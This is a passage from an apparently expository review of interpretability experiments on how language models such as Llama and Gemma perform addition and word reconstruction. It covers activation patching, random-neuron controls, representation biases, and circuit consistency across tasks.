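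Replacing the units activations lowered the probability of the base answer by 79 points, and 30 of those points (last column) went to answers that contain a digit that comes from neither sum or are not three-digit numbers. This may be because neurons outside the group also influence the units digit, so the model receives conflicting information, or because the replacement puts the model into a state that no real prompt would produce.

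The flip rates are slightly too high because Baeumel and colleagues chose the best of seven Fisher-score thresholds for each group using the same interventions. With 200 pairs, a rate of 51% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the choice of threshold can't explain much of the effect. When the first operand varied, the rates were 42.5%, 38.5% and 58.5%. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates for the second operand were lower, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

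These results show that the model uses information in the selected neurons, but not that those neurons do the adding. The units neurons could instead pass on the source's operand digits, 1 and 2, or their sum, 3, which other neurons had already calculated. Either would lead to 573.

### Sums with a carry

To test whether the groups also pass on carries, Baeumel and colleagues copied the activations of the units neurons from the run on 347+415 = 762 into the run on 347+231 = 578. The units digits in the first sum add up to 12. The model should answer 582 if the units neurons transmit both the 2 and the carry, and 572 if they transmit only the 2.

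The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The same happened with a carry from the tens to the hundreds. Tens activations from 347+482 = 829 mainly raised the probability of 528, the answer without the carry, rather than 628. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the groups work largely independently and that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

The way they selected the neurons makes this result less surprising. They computed the Fisher scores on sums without carries, so a neuron that is active only when there is a carry would have had the same activation on every prompt. The score can't detect such a neuron, so the neuron would have been missing from every group.

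The result also doesn't show that the tens neurons work independently of the units column. To solve 347+415, some part of the model has to adjust the tens digit based on the units digits. The tens neurons might do this themselves, using the operands that attention brings to the last token. If so, replacing only the units activations would leave the tens neurons with the base operands, which require no carry.

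A researcher could test this by putting the tens activations from 347+415 into the run on 347+231. The tens digits in 347+415 are 4 and 1, which add up to 5, or 6 with the carry. An answer of 568 would indicate that the tens neurons already include the carry, and 558 would indicate that they don't.

### Random groups of equal size

Baeumel and colleagues don't report the effect of replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons. Each of their groups contains perhaps a fifth of a layer's neurons, so replacing any group that large might disturb the model.

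The three groups partly serve as controls for one another. Replacing the hundreds activations raised the probability of the source's units digit by only 1 point, compared with 47 for the units activations, and a general disturbance would not produce this difference. Random groups would help to explain the 79-point drop in the probability of the base answer. If replacing a random fifth of each layer lowered that probability by 5 points, most of the drop would be due to the particular neurons selected, but if the decrease were 60 points, most would be due to the group's size.

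The random neurons should match the selected ones in how much they vary and in the length of their fixed vectors, since both determine how much a replacement changes the residual stream. This control is even more important for Gemma 2 9B, whose hundreds group contains most of the neurons in a layer. Replacing that group's activations raised the probability of the source's digit by about 90 percentage points, a result Baeumel and colleagues call "somewhat trivial". Replacing the activations of a random group of that size might raise the probability almost as much.

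Another useful control replaces every neuron except those in the units group. With 578 as the base answer and 859 as the source answer, the result should be 858. If the model outputs 859 instead, neurons outside the group are enough to determine the units digit.

### Why swapping similar activations may do nothing

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives an example of high similarity with a negligible effect. The paper studies how Llama 2 7B puts words together from pieces. The model has a single token for "folder", for example, but a researcher can also enter the word as two tokens, "fo" and "lder". To measure how well the model reconstructs the word, Busigin and Pinter compared the residual stream at the second piece with that of the single token, two layers before the end of the model. The cosine similarity was 0.94 for "folder" but only 0.51 for "food", also split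 after "fo".

They then took an output from the run on the successfully reconstructed word and put it into the run on the other word. If the replacement carried the necessary information, the final state should move towards the successful word. The final state's similarity to that word averaged about 0.43 without a replacement and 0.95 in the successful run. The results below give the percentage of this gap that each replacement closed.

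| Output replaced in layer 1 | Words with the same first token | Words with the same last token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1% | 53% |
| MLP output | 53% | Less than 28% |

For words with the same first token, the attention outputs had an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens. The corrected similarity is therefore (0.95 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.8, higher than any value in the addition experiment. Yet swapping these outputs removed only 1% of the shortfall.

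Swapping the attention output between "folder" and "food" is a poor test of whether the model uses it. At this position, the attention output mainly contains information about the first token. Both words start with "fo", so the swapped-in information is almost identical and a′ − a is close to zero. In pairs whose first tokens differ, such as "poor" ("po" + "or") and "error" ("err" + "or"), swapping the attention output of the same layer removed 53% of the shortfall.

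An intervention can test whether a model uses a shared subtask only if its two inputs have different subtasks. Swapping activations between inputs with the same subtask is a useful control. For example, 154+635 and 314+245 both have the units subtask 4+5. If the model uses nothing else from the units neurons, swapping their activations should leave both answers unchanged, even though the other columns differ. A change in the tens or hundreds digit would show that these neurons also influence those columns.

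Busigin and Pinter also included a control with unrelated words. They measured how often the model predicted the same next token as after the intact word. Swapping attention outputs between words with the same last token removed 42% of the difference between the failed and the successful word. Using an attention output from an unrelated word removed only 1%, so the effect depends on the information in the replacement and not merely on disturbing the model.

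### Used information that barely affects similarity

A model can also rely on information that hardly affects the similarity of its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even on lists they had not seen in training.

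*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses what this work means for studies that infer computation from activity. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%, even though the network used both in the same way, to make one yes-or-no decision each.

Corrected similarity roughly equals these shares of variance, so it would be over 0.5 for pairs that share the easy property and about 0.05 for pairs that share the hard one. This tenfold difference would reflect how the network learned the properties, not how much it needed them. Training the network on the hard property first reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

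The digits of a sum may also differ in difficulty. The sum's approximate size increases steadily with both operands, whereas its units digit returns to 0 after every 9, much as odd and even sums alternate. A larger gap in the hundreds neurons than in the units neurons would therefore not mean that the model relies more on the hundreds.

The bias also affects the choice of neurons. Even neurons that carried information about the hard property mostly responded more strongly to the easy one. Assigning each neuron to the digit for which it has the highest Fisher score could put such neurons in the wrong group. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, although the task, architecture and training method together could weaken or even reverse them.

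Conversely, networks can have similar activations without doing the same thing. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on several easy properties with networks trained on several hard ones. The activations of the networks trained on hard properties were more similar to those of the networks trained on easy properties than to one another, although the hard-property networks had all learned to solve the same tasks. The paper cites Friedman and colleagues (2023) and Braun and colleagues (2025) as further evidence that similarity in representation need not match similarity in computation.

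An extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Secure versions encrypt the same number differently each time. Two calculations with identical steps could then involve unrelated encrypted values, and a similarity test would find no gap. There is no evidence that language models do anything like this, but the example shows that finding no gap doesn't rule out a shared step.

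### One addition step in several tasks

The evidence for a shared step is stronger when activations from one task produce a predictable answer in another. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. August is the eighth month, so one way to answer is to calculate 6 + 8 = 14, then convert 14 to February.

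For each task, they searched for a small part of the residual stream that held the result. They adjusted a projection onto at most 16 dimensions until swapping only those dimensions between two prompts changed the answer as predicted. They then swapped this information between tasks, although they had not trained the projections for that.

Feucht and colleagues put the result of 6+8 into a question about months, which should make the model answer "February" whatever the original question was. In layer 18, such replacements produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they produced it about as often as the model answered ordinary questions correctly.

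They also put information from questions about months into plain sums. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. This is good evidence that the model had computed the sum before converting it to a month. When the model had answered a question about months incorrectly, putting information from that question into a plain sum still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many of its mistakes came from the conversion.

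Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 whose fixed vectors pointed most strongly into the part of the residual stream that held the result. They found 28 out of 14,336 for plain sums. The same criterion gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. Two random sets of 16 and 28 neurons would share 0.03 neurons on average.

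Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons are therefore responsible for most of what this MLP block contributes to addition. Their activation patterns were also similar across tasks, which the selection did not guarantee because it used the neurons' fixed vectors instead of their activations.

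These neurons would make a good positive control for the similarity test. A researcher could pair "6+8=" with "six months after August" and check whether the 28 neurons' activations are more similar for this pair than for random pairs from the same two tasks. If they were not, the test would probably be too insensitive to detect shared steps elsewhere.

The shared step differs slightly from the one Baeumel and colleagues proposed. The 28 neurons fall into clusters that track the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The remainder after division by 10 is the units digit, and the remainders for 2 and 5 depend only on that digit. The remainder after division by 20 also depends on whether the tens digit is odd or even, so this cluster isn't specific to one column. The two studies also use different models and number ranges, which makes them hard to compare directly.

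Feucht and colleagues changed the remainders directly in the residual stream to show that the model uses them, but this evidence is weaker because they had to make the altered signal ten times as strong as the original. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, acknowledges that this leaves the explanation incomplete. The replacements between tasks don't have this problem, because they use values the model itself produced.

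### Symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the same neurons when a calculation appears as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. In each format, they ranked neurons by how much replacing their activations changed the probability of the correct answer, and kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three.

They then looked for calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed run. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

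The random control shows that the particular neurons matter. But the replacements covered layers from 16 onwards, and a simple classifier could read the answer from the residual stream by layer 19. Many of the transferred activations may have contained the answer. If so, the failed run didn't have to calculate it, and its correction doesn't show that the two formats share the calculation. A researcher could check this by transferring only the activations from layers 16 to 18.

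Naganna and colleagues also tested the shared neurons without transferring an answer, by replacing their activations with averages over many prompts. This quickly reduced the model's preference for the correct answer in every format, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. When they kept about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and replaced only the others' activations, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct answer in addition and subtraction.

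A neuron can also matter in several formats without playing the same role in each. Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons by the simple rules they seemed to follow. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same classification in all three formats, and averaged over the four operations, the figure was 31%, but the classifications overlapped much more than expected by chance. A similarity test on pairs written in different formats could show whether the neurons also respond to individual calculations in the same way across formats.

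### Consistency across inputs and specificity to a task

Neurons or larger components can be important for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined this in five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with individual MLP neurons. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of its examples.

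They measured consistency as the share of an example's important parts that belonged to the task's circuit. For each task, they also compared the accuracy lost from removing its own circuit with the average accuracy lost from removing the other tasks' circuits. They did everything with two methods of estimating importance, so the table gives two values for each result.

| | Whole components | Neurons |
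|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit | 89% and 78% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to that task. The circuits of different tasks overlapped heavily, mainly because they contained many of the same MLP blocks, so finding that two inputs both depend on the MLP block in layer 18 is weak evidence that they share a step. Neuron circuits hardly overlapped between tasks, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark, but few neurons were important for most examples of a task.

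The choice of method also affects which neurons are selected. When Li and Subramani used both methods on the same task, the two neuron circuits had an overlap of only 0.16, where 0 means no shared neurons and 1 means identical sets. A claim that particular neurons perform a step is more convincing if several methods select the same neurons.

The low consistency of neurons is compatible with groups that handle single digits. If a neuron matters only for the hundreds subtask 1+6, it will be important in about 1 in 36 additions without carries, so it can't reach the threshold of half the examples. A neuron that matters for every even answer would only just reach it. An analysis of addition as a whole can therefore miss neurons that are perfectly consistent within a subtask.

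To measure consistency within a subtask, a researcher could list the most important neurons for each addition and check whether these lists overlap more in same-subtask pairs than in random pairs. This comparison works like the similarity gap and needs the same matched pairs, but it uses the neurons' estimated effects on the answer instead of their activations.
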